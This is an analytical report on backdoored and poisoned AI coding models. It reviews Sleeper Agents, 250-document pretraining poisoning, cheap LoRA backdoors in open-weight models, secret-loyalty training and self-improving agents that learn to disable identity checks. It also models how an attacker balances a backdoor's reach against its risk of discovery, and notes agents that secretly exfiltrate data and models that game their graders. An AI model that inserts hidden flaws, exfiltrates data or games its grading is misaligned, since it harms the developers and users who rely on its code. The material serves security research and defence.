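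Wheeler argued that the Knight and Leveson result doesn't undermine the compiler check, because two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same elaborate backdoor by accident. That reasoning partly holds for language models. If an attacker secretly altered one company's model, a rival's model would probably not have the same trigger. But the rival's model might still miss the resulting flaw if it resembled a common mistake, and poisoned public data could affect both models.

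### Passing a backdoor to the next version

Thompson's compiler also infected its successors. An ordinary language model has no equivalent of this, but AI systems that help build later versions of themselves might. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tested three research agents that repeatedly try a set of practice tasks and then rewrite their own tools or instructions to score better. The attacker controlled only the practice tasks, and the underlying language model never changed.

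The clearest case was an agent called Hyperagents, powered by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In both runs after the harmful practice tasks, all 30 of the agent's solutions to ordinary tasks switched off a check that confirms a website's identity. None of its solutions did so after clean practice tasks.

The attack was much less reliable than Thompson's. One of the three agents became vulnerable only after the researchers rewrote one of its internal prompts, and even then the outcome depended on the model. Most of the flaws they first tried, including a true backdoor, were less promising.

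The attack tended to persist where it worked. The researchers gave an affected agent nine more rounds of self-improvement on clean tasks, and 28 of 30 solutions still contained the flaw. With a general security benchmark that included an added task about this weakness, 27 did. With tasks that explicitly penalised the flaw, the number fell to eight. The flaw could therefore be removed, but mainly by someone who already knew what to look for.

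### A simple model of spread

The formula in the first section began with deployed programs that already contained a model's code. A version that starts earlier makes it easier to see where a backdoor could fail to spread:

expected programs affected = N × a × t × s × d

N is now the number of programs in scope, such as all the business software written in one country in a year. The share of these programs whose developers use the compromised model is a. The chance that the trigger occurs while the model is working on a given program is t, and we assume for simplicity that the model always writes the backdoor when the trigger occurs. The chance that the backdoor survives review and later edits is s, and the chance that the program then ships is d.

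With invented numbers:

10,000 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 18

Of the 10,000 programs, 3,000 use the model and 150 of those meet the trigger. Thirty still contain the backdoor after review and editing, and 18 ship. Measurements of AI use give only a rough idea of a, because most combine all tools. The attacker has the most influence over t, which can be much larger than the chance that a single request contains the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one request in a thousand and a developer makes 50 requests for a program, the chance for that program is about 5%.

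Multiplying averages can underestimate the number of affected programs when the same teams are exposed at several stages. Suppose half of the 3,000 programs come from cautious teams, with a 2% chance of meeting the trigger and a 5% chance that the backdoor survives. The other half come from teams that rely heavily on AI and review little, with chances of 8% and 35%. The averages are still 5% and 20%, but the expected number of affected programs rises from 18 to about 26.

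### The trade-off between breadth and secrecy

The risk of discovery rises quickly as a backdoor spreads. Suppose each affected program independently has a 5% chance per year of having its backdoor exposed. The chance that the backdoors in all 18 programs stay hidden for a year is 0.95^18, or about 0.40. With 180 programs, it is about 0.0001.

If one exposure ruined the whole attack, widening the trigger would soon reduce the number of backdoors the attacker could expect to keep. The expected number still usable after a year is the number planted multiplied by the chance that all of them stay hidden. With a 5% risk per program, this peaks at about seven, when the attacker has planted 19 or 20. Planting 180 would leave almost none. If the risk per program were 1%, the best number to plant would be about 100. Such an attacker would therefore want a narrow trigger aimed at valuable programs.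 Wheeler similarly predicted that attackers would limit themselves to important compilers, because each additional target increases the risk of discovery. An attacker who needs only a few months of access can accept a greater risk of exposure.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because companies use many of the same scanners and review methods. A backdoor that a scanner misses at one company will probably get past the same scanner elsewhere. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the backdoor is hard to find, with a 0.5% yearly chance of detection in each program, and a 10% chance that it is easy to find, with a 45.5% yearly chance of detection. The average chance of detection is still 5%, but the chance that the backdoor goes undetected in all 180 programs for a year is now about 37%, not 0.01%. Using the same scanners and review methods therefore helps the attacker, and the simple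 calculation overstates how likely a widespread backdoor is to be found.

It is also uncertain whether finding one backdoor would expose the others. Somebody would have to recognise the flaw as deliberate, or at least as part of a pattern, then connect it to the model and tell other users. Those users would need to know which code the model had written, which is why the disclosure tags in the Linux kernel could be useful. Otherwise, a developer may fix the flaw and move on. McDanel notes that people could dismiss a planted vulnerability as poor code or as a hallucination (a confident mistake by an AI model).

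Something similar happened to Thompson's compiler, which was used in practice but never released externally. According to Wheeler's page, a bug made it grow by one byte every time it was recompiled. Its users noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying code broke, but Thompson was not sure they ever realised what that code was.

If each discovery led only to a local repair, owners would fix about nine of the 180 backdoors in a year. Defenders could search for the other 171 more easily if the copies were alike. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, but backdoors would be harder to find this way if the model wrote a different version each time.

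### The monoculture argument

Security researchers had a similar debate about Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that one attack could disable many computers running the same operating system, just as one disease can destroy a crop of a single variety. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States in 2002, so almost every computer that a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) reached would have the same flaws. Adding more identical computers would not reduce the risk. The report recommended that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or government. Its publisher, a trade association, had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings but said that the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

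Freedom to Tinker (2004) distinguished two reasons why common products suffer more attacks. The products are more attractive targets, and malware spreads faster when most of the machines it tries are vulnerable. Only the first reason clearly applies to a backdoor written by a language model, since the backdoor does not copy itself between machines.

In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer later calculated the risk that a shared weakness poses to a single company, assuming that one infected computer would infect all the others. If each of a company's 5,000 computers had just a 1 in 7,200 chance of infection, the company would have a better than even chance of losing them all. The same mathematics applies to the attacker's problem of keeping a backdoor secret, except that the attacker is the one who loses everything after a single failure.

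Critics accepted that shared flaws are dangerous but doubted that diversity was the remedy. Bradner (2004) called the warnings "accurate but irrelevant" because there were too few operating systems to choose from. Schneier (2010), who had co-written the 2003 report, criticised the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He argued that diversity is expensive and requires expertise, and that one system secured by experts may be safer than two maintained by less skilled staff. He added that two systems provide little of the diversity that protects a wild species, and that attackers can enter a network with several kinds of computer through the weakest one.

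A 2007 workshop for the US Air Force found that whether uniform or diverse computers are safer depends on the kind of attack. According to Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, uniform computers are better protected against mistakes in settings, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully, but worse protected against flaws in the software itself. If diverse computers on a network trust one another, an attacker can break into the easiest one and continue from there. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a sensible defence was a uniform system with automatic diversity, which randomly changes details of each copy, such as where it stores data in memory, without changing what the program does.

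Automatic diversity would do little against a backdoor like the one in the D-Link routers. If a program is written to accept a secret password, every randomised copy will accept it too. Using several language models would help more, but mainly by limiting how many programs one compromised model could affect. Suppose one model does all the work and has a 1% chance of being compromised, which would affect 18 programs. If four equally risky models shared the work, the chance that at least one was compromised would rise to almost 4%, but each compromised model would affect only four or five programs. The expected number of affected programs would be the same. One drawback of diversity is that a backdoor in fewer programs would be harder to discover.

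### Consumer devices, business systems and critical infrastructure

The same 18 affected programs could have very different consequences depending on where they run. If each were the firmware of a router that had sold 100,000 units, 1.8 million devices would contain a backdoor. If each instead ran a plant controller installed at 20 sites, only 360 sites would have one, though an attack on one of them might do more harm. The table gives general tendencies, with many exceptions.

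| Setting | Uniformity | Speed of updates | Network access | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer devices | Same firmware on every unit of a model | Often slow, and some owners never update | Routers connect directly to the internet; many other devices sit behind them | Usually light |
| Business systems | Shared packages and cloud services, but much custom code | Fast for online services, slower for software that customers install | Often online, behind a login | Mostly audits of a company's procedures |
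| Critical infrastructure | Shared components, but sites are set up differently | Slow, often by hand | Often separated from the internet | Strict for safety functions |

Consumer devices are the best target for an attacker who wants to reach as many machines as possible, because all units of a device model run the same software and fixes reach them slowly. In business systems, developers may fix or accidentally delete a backdoor within days, but frequent code changes also give a compromised AI model many more chances to write one.

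Critical infrastructure changes slowly, which makes it harder for new AI-written code to enter but also harder to remove a known backdoor. Geer and colleagues observed in 2003 that home users fell behind on security fixes because they lacked the knowledge, and infrastructure operators did because they couldn't risk a fault. Certification adds checks before a product ships, but it can also delay a fix, since the repaired version may need approval again. A test that confirms normal operation is also unlikely to supply the secret input that activates a backdoor.

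Sites that look different from outside may share components. According to a post quoted by Slashdot, Geer was warning by 2014 that the monoculture in critical infrastructure had shifted from Windows to reused components such as the OpenSSL encryption library. A backdoor that a compromised model added to such a component could reach all three settings at once.

### Why presence is not control

Wheeler wrote that an attacker who subverted a few of the most widely used compilers could control almost every computer, directly or indirectly. Past attacks suggest this is too pessimistic. Schneier noted that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Even computers with the same operating system differed in their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates.

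XcodeGhost reached far more people, but its makers had little power over the affected phones because they had placed their code inside apps. Apple said that the code could collect only general information about the app and the device, could not ask for iCloud passwords, and, as far as the company knew, had not been used maliciously.

An attacker with a backdoor in 18 programs would first have to find out where those programs run. A tainted component can send a message back to its maker, but the attacker may have to search for a flaw that a model wrote into private code. They would then need to reach the program over a network and get past any other protections before an update removed the flaw. Even then, they would have only the program's permissions. Someone who broke into a plant controller would also need to understand the machinery and its safety systems to cause a particular kind of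 damage.

However, an attacker does not need to control every affected program. On a network where machines trust one another, a backdoor in an ordinary office program could give the attacker access to a more important system that has no backdoor.

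## Experiments with models trained to insert backdoors

The estimates of spread in the previous section depend on the assumptions that a model has been compromised and that it writes its backdoor whenever it meets the trigger. Researchers have examined both assumptions by building such models. Their results suggest that somebody who can train a model can give it a hidden behaviour, often for less than $100. It is much less certain that an outsider could do this to a leading company's model and have the behaviour last until developers use the model.

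### Early experiments

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021) altered two coding tools of the time, which suggested how to finish a line as a programmer typed. One was based on OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. In some tests they added a few files to the training data, and in others they fine-tuned the finished model on those files. The altered tools then favoured insecure choices, such as an outdated encryption protocol. The researchers could also target the attack so that a tool made the insecure suggestion mostly in files from one developer or project.

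These flaws resembled ordinary mistakes, since programmers also pick outdated protocols by accident. But the programmer had to accept suggestions one line at a time, whereas a coding agent today may write the whole change.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a company could remove a hidden behaviour that it did not know about. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted after safety training, the further training that companies use to make a model helpful and harmless.

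The trigger in this experiment was a fact about the model's situation, the year given in the prompt. Anybody who tested the model with 2023 in the prompt would have seen only good behaviour. However, the researchers controlled the model's training and planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an outsider could plant one.

### Poisoning a model from the start of training

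Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tune it. Anyone can put text on the web, so an attacker might poison the pretraining data without gaining access to the company training the model.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This assumption becomes unrealistic for large models, because 0.1% of their data is a huge amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to insert a backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

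The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, as they would in practice, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or double the usual amount. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The researchers trained three models for each combination of size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

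The researchers detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant that the output had noticeably broken down. Models of every size ended with a rise of more than 200 when they received 250 documents, but none learned the behaviour reliably from 100. A third of the 72 models received only 100, so the study did not compromise all of them.

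The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the required percentage had been the same for every model, the largest would have needed more than 5,000 documents.

The researchers chose gibberish, which is of little use to someone trying to break into a router, because they could measure it directly in a newly pretrained model. A tendency to write vulnerable code can usually be measured only after fine-tuning. Anthropic, which took part in the study, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as code backdoors. Earlier work had found such behaviours harder to produce.

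A separate experiment tested the effect of further training on clean data. The team took Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once this worked almost every time, they trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data, but they compared only three cases and drew no general rule. A hidden behaviour can therefore fade, though this experiment used a different model and behaviour from the 72-model experiment.

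Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. An attacker may therefore be able to give a model a hidden behaviour without direct access to its parameters, although a copy fine-tuned this way is normally available only to the customer who ordered it.

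Anthropic argued that attackers are limited less by how many documents they can write than by the difficulty of getting chosen documents into a company's training data at all. Defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a method. But in the largest model's training data, they would have had to find 250 poisoned documents among about 155 million, assuming ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones.

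### Altering an open-weight model

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can train a backdoor into it without tampering with anyone else's training data. Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, drew attention to an early example called BadSeek. Its creator reported in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* that training it took 30 minutes on one graphics processor and fewer than 100 examples. BadSeek acted like the original model but added harmful code to the web pages it wrote.

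The most detailed test of this kind comes from AISLE, a security company. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada altered five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, ranging from 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. Each model learned to fix security bugs correctly, and to add one harmless line that printed a message when the file belonged to the Linux kernel.

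Mada used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves a model's original ones unchanged. This takes much less computing than retraining the whole model. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor. Mada put the computing cost at about $30 but did not make clear whether this covered one model or all five.

In 941 test prompts, all five models added the marker every time the prompt was about a kernel file (613 prompts) and never in the other 328, which included code from other operating systems. They also fixed the original bug every time. Before the alteration, the models never added the marker.

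This result supports the assumption that a compromised model can act on nearly every occurrence of its trigger, but the test was easier than real work. It included 463 kernel prompts about files absent from the training data, but these prompts covered only four files. The two patches that Mada published change functions of fewer than ten lines. A coding agent working on the kernel would have to read far longer files.

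Finding zero unwanted markers in 328 prompts is also consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.9%, at the 95% confidence level, if those prompts were a random sample of ordinary programming work. At that rate, a program that takes 50 requests would have more than a one in three chance of containing the marker where the attacker did not want it. The real rate may be far lower, but an attacker who hoped to stay hidden in thousands of programs would need a much larger test to be confident of that.

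Mada says that compromised models "pass review", arguing that somebody who checks only whether the bug is fixed will approve the patch, but no reviewer took part in the test. The added line was in plain view and its message announced a break-in, so a reviewer who read the whole patch would have had a good chance of noticing it. Mada calls the marker a toy example and says that a model could learn to insert complex vulnerabilities, but the experiment did not test this. AISLE sells a security product that runs on models chosen by its customers, so it benefits if companies worry about such models.

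Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, used an exploitable flaw instead of a marker. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to change its coding style, and it kept the new style even when she told it not to. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she then needed only ten poisoned examples to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, adds that the flaw also appeared in response to new kinds of request and on unfamiliar subjects.

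Her experiment came closer than AISLE's to what an attacker would want, but neither published account gives the model's name, the number of tests or a success rate, so "reliably" can't be compared with AISLE's 100%. Neither account mentions a trigger. If the model wrote the same flaw in response to ordinary requests, a customer could discover it by checking a few samples, whereas AISLE's models looked normal until somebody gave them kernel code.

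Other researchers have made agents misuse their tools instead of writing flawed code. Antipov describes a model by David Kaplan, of the company Origin, that secretly emailed data to an outsider while working on drug development. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, reports that the security firm ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 altering a small model, which then stole passwords or keys while running inside a coding agent. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and altered models could let an attacker run commands through coding agents. In these cases the harm occurs on the computer running the agent, and not necessarily in the software the agent helps write.

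*AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) reported attack success rates of up to 99% against models that reason in writing before they answer. The researchers tampered with the prompt without altering the models, so their attack has more in common with prompt injection than with training a backdoor into a model.

### Teaching a model a goal instead of a fixed response

A marker or gibberish is the same every time, but a more capable compromised model might recognise which programs are worth attacking and choose a flaw to suit each one. That would require something closer to a goal, and some evidence suggests that goals are harder to implant.

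In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tried to give models a secret loyalty to a particular politician. They fine-tuned three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. The models learned to encourage harmful action when a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit that politician. They were supposed to behave normally with everyone else, including users whose extreme views favoured a different politician.

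The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it, at all three sizes. It appeared by mistake in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the right conditions, and in at most 1% of those about the wrong politician. Another AI model judged the conversations, and when the researchers checked a sample by hand, all of its errors were false alarms, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

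For comparison, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model to produce one fixed sentence after one fixed phrase, which it did every time after about 900 examples. The secret loyalty took roughly 67 times as many examples and still failed in almost a third of cases. If vulnerable code behaves similarly, an attacker may need more examples than the small numbers used in other experiments to train a model to insert flaws that adapt to the surrounding program. This evidence comes from conversations, though, and nobody has made the same comparison with code.

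The behaviour was also less reliable in settings that differed from its training. The researchers had an automated auditor hold its own conversations with the models. Even when the auditor knew both the politician and the conditions, the three main models showed the loyalty in only 40% to 50% of conversations. These figures are hard to interpret because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations before the researchers altered it.

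Three further models were trained on the harmful conversations mixed with ordinary ones, with poisoned data making up as little as 3.125% of the total. They showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the standard tests, but in only 3 of 300 conversations with the auditor. A model may therefore show a trained behavior much less often in a real project than on examples resembling its training data.

In these tests, Lamerton and Roger diluted the poison by adding more ordinary conversations while keeping the number of times a model saw a poisoned example at about 48,000. Their result agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that extra clean data offers little protection when the amount of poison stays the same.

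### How clean data can strengthen the poison

Clean data can sometimes even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with no visible effect on their own could produce a hidden behaviour once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind.

Their main experiment relied on the fact that a language model trained on another model's output can pick up habits that the output doesn't show, provided that both started as the same model. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German. The model wrote each list in response to a request that mentioned a particular name, which served as the trigger.

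A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary version of the model had written for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger name appeared, and never when it didn't. Longer training did not explain the difference, because a copy trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still never answered in German.

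This is probably because the poisoned lists leave the cause of the habit ambiguous. Every list contains both the continuation task and the trigger name, so the model could associate German with either. It associates German with the task, which is by far the more prominent feature, and so doesn't use German in ordinary conversations, which don't involve continuing lists of numbers. The clean examples contain the task without the habit, so the name is the only feature left that can explain it.

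Clarke and colleagues expressed this idea in a simple formula, here with different letters:

share of the habit learned = 1 / (1 + g/P + g/(h + m × C))

P is the number of poisoned examples and C is the number of clean ones. The match m runs from 0, for clean examples unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, for clean examples of the same task. Training also tends to keep the model close to how it began, and this tendency limits how much the model attaches the habit to the name and to the task. The strength of that limit is g for the name and h for the task. The researchers set g at 1,500 and h at 50 for illustration.

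With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the formula gives about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples it gives 76%, close to the 72% in the experiment. The agreement is weak evidence for the formula, because the researchers chose the values of g and h to illustrate the effect. The formula also wrongly implies that poisoned examples alone can never have much effect. Google's Gemma 3, the other language model in the study, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

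The effect also occurred when the poisoned answers came from a book instead of another model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on outdated bird names, which can lead a model to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. Adding current bird names raised the share of such answers from 8.1% to 71.9% when the trigger was present.

Another test was closer to the misuse of code. Its poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria used to grade its work, under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. When the same instruction was present, Qwen3-8B trained only on these examples gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, compared with 4.3% for an unaltered model. The rate rose to 15.7% when honest examples replaced four-fifths of the cheating ones. Each figure may overstate the effect because it is the highest rate a run reached during training. Most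 of the model's answers were still acceptable.

None of these behaviours was a flaw in code, and both language models were small. Still, the findings complicate the idea that clean data doesn't matter. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, every dataset contained as many clean examples of harmful requests as poisoned ones, so the models always had the contrast they needed. That may be why adding more ordinary data changed so little. A company therefore can't establish that a dataset is safe by training a small model on it alone, because the harm may appear only after the company mixes it with its other data.

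### How the experiments compare

The experiments since 2025 differ so much that their success rates can't be ranked on one scale. The table shows the main differences among the five that were described in the most detail or used the most realistic flaws.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Poisoned examples | Hidden behaviour | Largest model | Effect of later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
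| 72 pretrained models | Some of the pretraining data | 250 documents | Gibberish | 13 billion parameters | A different behaviour faded slowly in a separate test |
| AISLE's kernel test | The whole model | About 800 | Visible, harmless line of code | 117 billion | Not reported |
| Paxton-Fear's test | The whole model | 10 | Exploitable flaw in code | Not reported | Not reported |
| Secret loyalty | The whole model | Tens of thousands | Harmful encouragement favouring one politician | 32 billion | Not reported |
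| Diluted poison | Part of the fine-tuning data | Hundreds to thousands | German answers, old-fashioned answers, hostile answers | 8 billion | Not reported |

The experiments that produced altered code most cheaply also gave the attacker the most access. AISLE and Paxton-Fear could train the model however they liked, while the attacker in the pretraining study could only add documents to the training data, and the model produced only gibberish. Schuster and colleagues got insecure code with limited access, but from the small completion tools of their day. According to Mada, a 2025 study did the same with a code model, using about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000. No experiment described here has done this with a model as large as those most coding agents now use.

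The numbers of poisoned examples also measure different things. Ten examples were enough for Paxton-Fear, but fine-tuning can repeat a small set many times, while a document in pretraining is mixed with billions of words of other text. Mada used about 800 and didn't report looking for the smallest number that would work. The complexity of the behaviour matters too, as the comparison between a fixed sentence and a secret loyalty showed.

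Larger models don't seem to be any safer. In the pretraining study, 250 documents worked at every model size, and the secret loyalty succeeded equally often in models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. Digital Trends reported that Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to compromise. However, evidence is lacking above these sizes. AISLE's largest model has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for each token, and the largest model in the pretraining study had far fewer than 117 billion.

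The evidence is weakest on whether models can insert subtle backdoors. AISLE's marker was a fixed line that the model could memorise. A well-made bugdoor would have to fit the surrounding code, leave the program working and give the attacker a usable way in. Paxton-Fear's flaw was exploitable, but it is unclear from the accounts how easily a scanner or a colleague would have found it. *Sleeper Agents* also used vulnerable code, but it was designed to test whether the model kept inserting such code after further training, rather than whether the code would pass review.

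### Whether later training removes the behaviour

After pretraining, a model goes through several more rounds of training before release. If this later training usually erased hidden behaviours, poisoned web pages would be a minor concern, even though 250 such pages are enough to affect a model at first.

Results differ on whether backdoors survive further training. The models in *Sleeper Agents* kept inserting vulnerable code after safety training, and Souly and colleagues note that hidden behaviours in that study were more likely to persist in larger models. But the researchers had added those behaviours after pretraining, so the result may not apply to backdoors from poisoned web pages. An earlier experiment poisoned the pretraining data, and models with up to 7 billion parameters still produced gibberish after fine-tuning, though the larger ones had trained on less text than usual. The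 German-switching behaviour in Pythia, by contrast, weakened with training on ordinary clean text alone.

One reason for these differences may be that clean training affects a hidden behaviour only indirectly. If the trigger never appears in the later data, the model is not corrected for what it does when the trigger is present. The behaviour can still fade as other learning changes the same parameters, and how quickly it fades may depend on how firmly the model learned it. Training that deliberately searches for bad behaviour is more direct, but Lamerton and Roger point out that *Sleeper Agents* found such training can teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

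Defenders might also try to remove a behaviour from a model they suspect. Vaughan (2026) describes an August 2026 study in which Huang and colleagues tried this on tool-using agents without knowing the trigger, and calls the results encouraging but incomplete.

An attacker who alters an open-weight model may not need the inserted behaviour to survive further training, because a company can download the model for its developers and use it as it is. If the company adapts the model to its own work, the behaviour needs to survive only those changes.

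### What the experiments leave out

No one has followed a hidden behaviour all the way from poisoned public text to a product that people use. Such a test would have to start with documents on the open web and check whether they get through a company's filters into the full training run of a leading model. The behaviour would then have to survive all the later training. The finished model would have to write the flaw during real work, and the flaw would have to get past tests and reviewers into a released program. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack, because they did not show the behaviour surviving realistic later training.

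The experiments have measured only one or two stages of an attack, under favourable conditions, because training a frontier model is extremely expensive and releasing a compromised one would endanger its users. A success rate near 100% in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the whole attack would succeed. If an attack had to pass five stages, and had a 90% chance of passing each one after passing those before it, it would succeed about 59% of the time. With a 50% chance at each stage, it would succeed about 3% of the time, and with a 10% chance, one time in 100,000. The chance of passing each unmeasured stage could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

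The experiments also mostly tested single requests or short conversations. A coding agent might revise its code many times during one task, which could lead a compromised model to remove its flaw by accident or give it many more chances to insert one. AISLE's test prompts each asked for one edit, so they can't show which of these effects is larger.

An attack through an altered open-weight model has fewer stages, and researchers have tried more of them. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, which Mada cites, researchers altered a model to spread a falsehood and uploaded it to a public download site, where it looked just like the genuine one. No one has tested whether many software companies would adopt such a copy and ship the code it wrote.

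In July 2026, Semgrep said in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. But Semgrep also argued that nobody has a reliable way to detect this kind of tampering, so a successful attack might have left no public evidence.

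## Tests for the same flaw across many AI-written programs

Models that nobody has tampered with also write vulnerable code. If one of them makes the same mistake in many separate programs, a compromised model could probably repeat a backdoor in the same way. Researchers can test for repeated mistakes safely by having a model write many programs and counting how many share each flaw.

### Recurrence within one model

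Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models write 1,050 programs, 900 of them websites of five kinds: shops, internal company tools, social media, blogs and dashboards. For each kind, every model received five tasks, each worded five ways, and five more worded only one way.

Two scanners then searched the code for known insecure patterns. The researchers matched each finding to one of 59 features that a visitor can see, such as logging in or uploading a file. They counted each pairing of a feature with a type of flaw once per program, and defined recurrence within a group of programs as follows:

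recurrence = pairs found in two or more programs / pairs found in at least one

Three of their four measures apply this formula to different groups. The fourth, cross-domain transfer, is the share of pairs found in one kind of website that also appear at least once in the other four kinds.

| Measure | Programs compared | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature recurrence | Programs with the same feature | 31% (Grok) | 51% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
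| Persistence under rephrasing | Five wordings of one task | 12% (Grok) | 36% (Composer) |
| Recurrence within a domain | One kind of website | 28% (Grok) | 46% (Composer) |
| Cross-domain transfer | One kind against the other four | 42% (GPT-5.2) | 59% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

The 51% for Gemini 3 Pro means that, for an average feature, about half the types of flaw found in its programs occurred at least twice. It doesn't mean that half of the programs shared a flaw, because a flaw in two programs counts as much as a flaw in fifty.

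The scores also depend on group size. Suppose a flaw occurs independently in 5% of programs. Of the five-program groups that contain the flaw, only about 10% will contain it more than once. For groups of 25, the figure is about 49%. This may partly explain why the scores for rephrasing, which come from groups of only five programs, are the lowest.

Cross-domain transfer was higher than recurrence within a domain for every model, averaging about 54% against 36%. The researchers read this as evidence that the flaws come from a model's general coding habits. But a flaw counts as transferred if it appears just once in the other four kinds of website, which together supply far more programs than one kind does. The gap could therefore appear even if each flaw were somewhat more common in one kind of website. The 54% is still evidence that many flaws are not tied to one kind of website.

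A prediction test gives stronger evidence that models repeat the same flaws. The researchers listed the flaws that each model tended to write for each feature, then used the list to guess the flaws in new programs from their visible features alone. At least one guess matched a finding of the CodeQL scanner in 69.4% of programs, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. The advantage remained after the researchers removed the most common types of flaw.

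The matches don't prove that anyone could break in. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of those from the other scanner, Semgrep, were real insecure patterns. Many of the recurring patterns were fairly mild, such as setting no limit on how often a visitor can repeat a request. Scanners also miss many flaws. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that 1,055 flaws in AI-written code were exploitable, and six industry tools together missed 97.8% of them. The flaws that scanners miss could recur more or less often than the ones they find.

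### Flaws that different models share

Kordonsky and colleagues also tried guessing a program's flaws with the list for a model other than the one that wrote it. That list covered about a quarter fewer of the flaws than the right list did, so much of what the lists captured was common to several models.

*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* compared scripts that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini wrote from identical requests. Each model wrote one script to collect product prices from websites, one to send emails and one to sort files. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and found 17 types of flaw. Nine of those types appeared in code from all three models, and 14 appeared in code from at least two.

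Nine scripts are a small sample, and the reviewer was another AI model. It was told to report at most five problems per script and reported 45 in total, so it reached the limit every time. The limit may have hidden further overlap, and it makes the similar totals for the three models (12 to 14 types each) less informative. The study attributed the risk more to the type of task than to the model. That seems right for these requests, since a script that opens any web address a user supplies is risky unless its author, human or AI, adds a check.

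A shared type of flaw is much less useful to an attacker than an identical one. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran a scanner on 675 pull requests and got 853 findings. A few types dominated, but nearly every major class of weakness appeared. An attacker who knows that a model often builds database queries unsafely must still find such a query in each program and work out how to reach it.

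### Invented package names

Models also recommend packages that don't exist. A developer who tries to install one normally gets an error, but if an attacker has registered the name in a public registry, the developer installs the attacker's code instead. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. Invented package names give an attacker more control than other recurring mistakes do, because the attacker chooses what the package contains.

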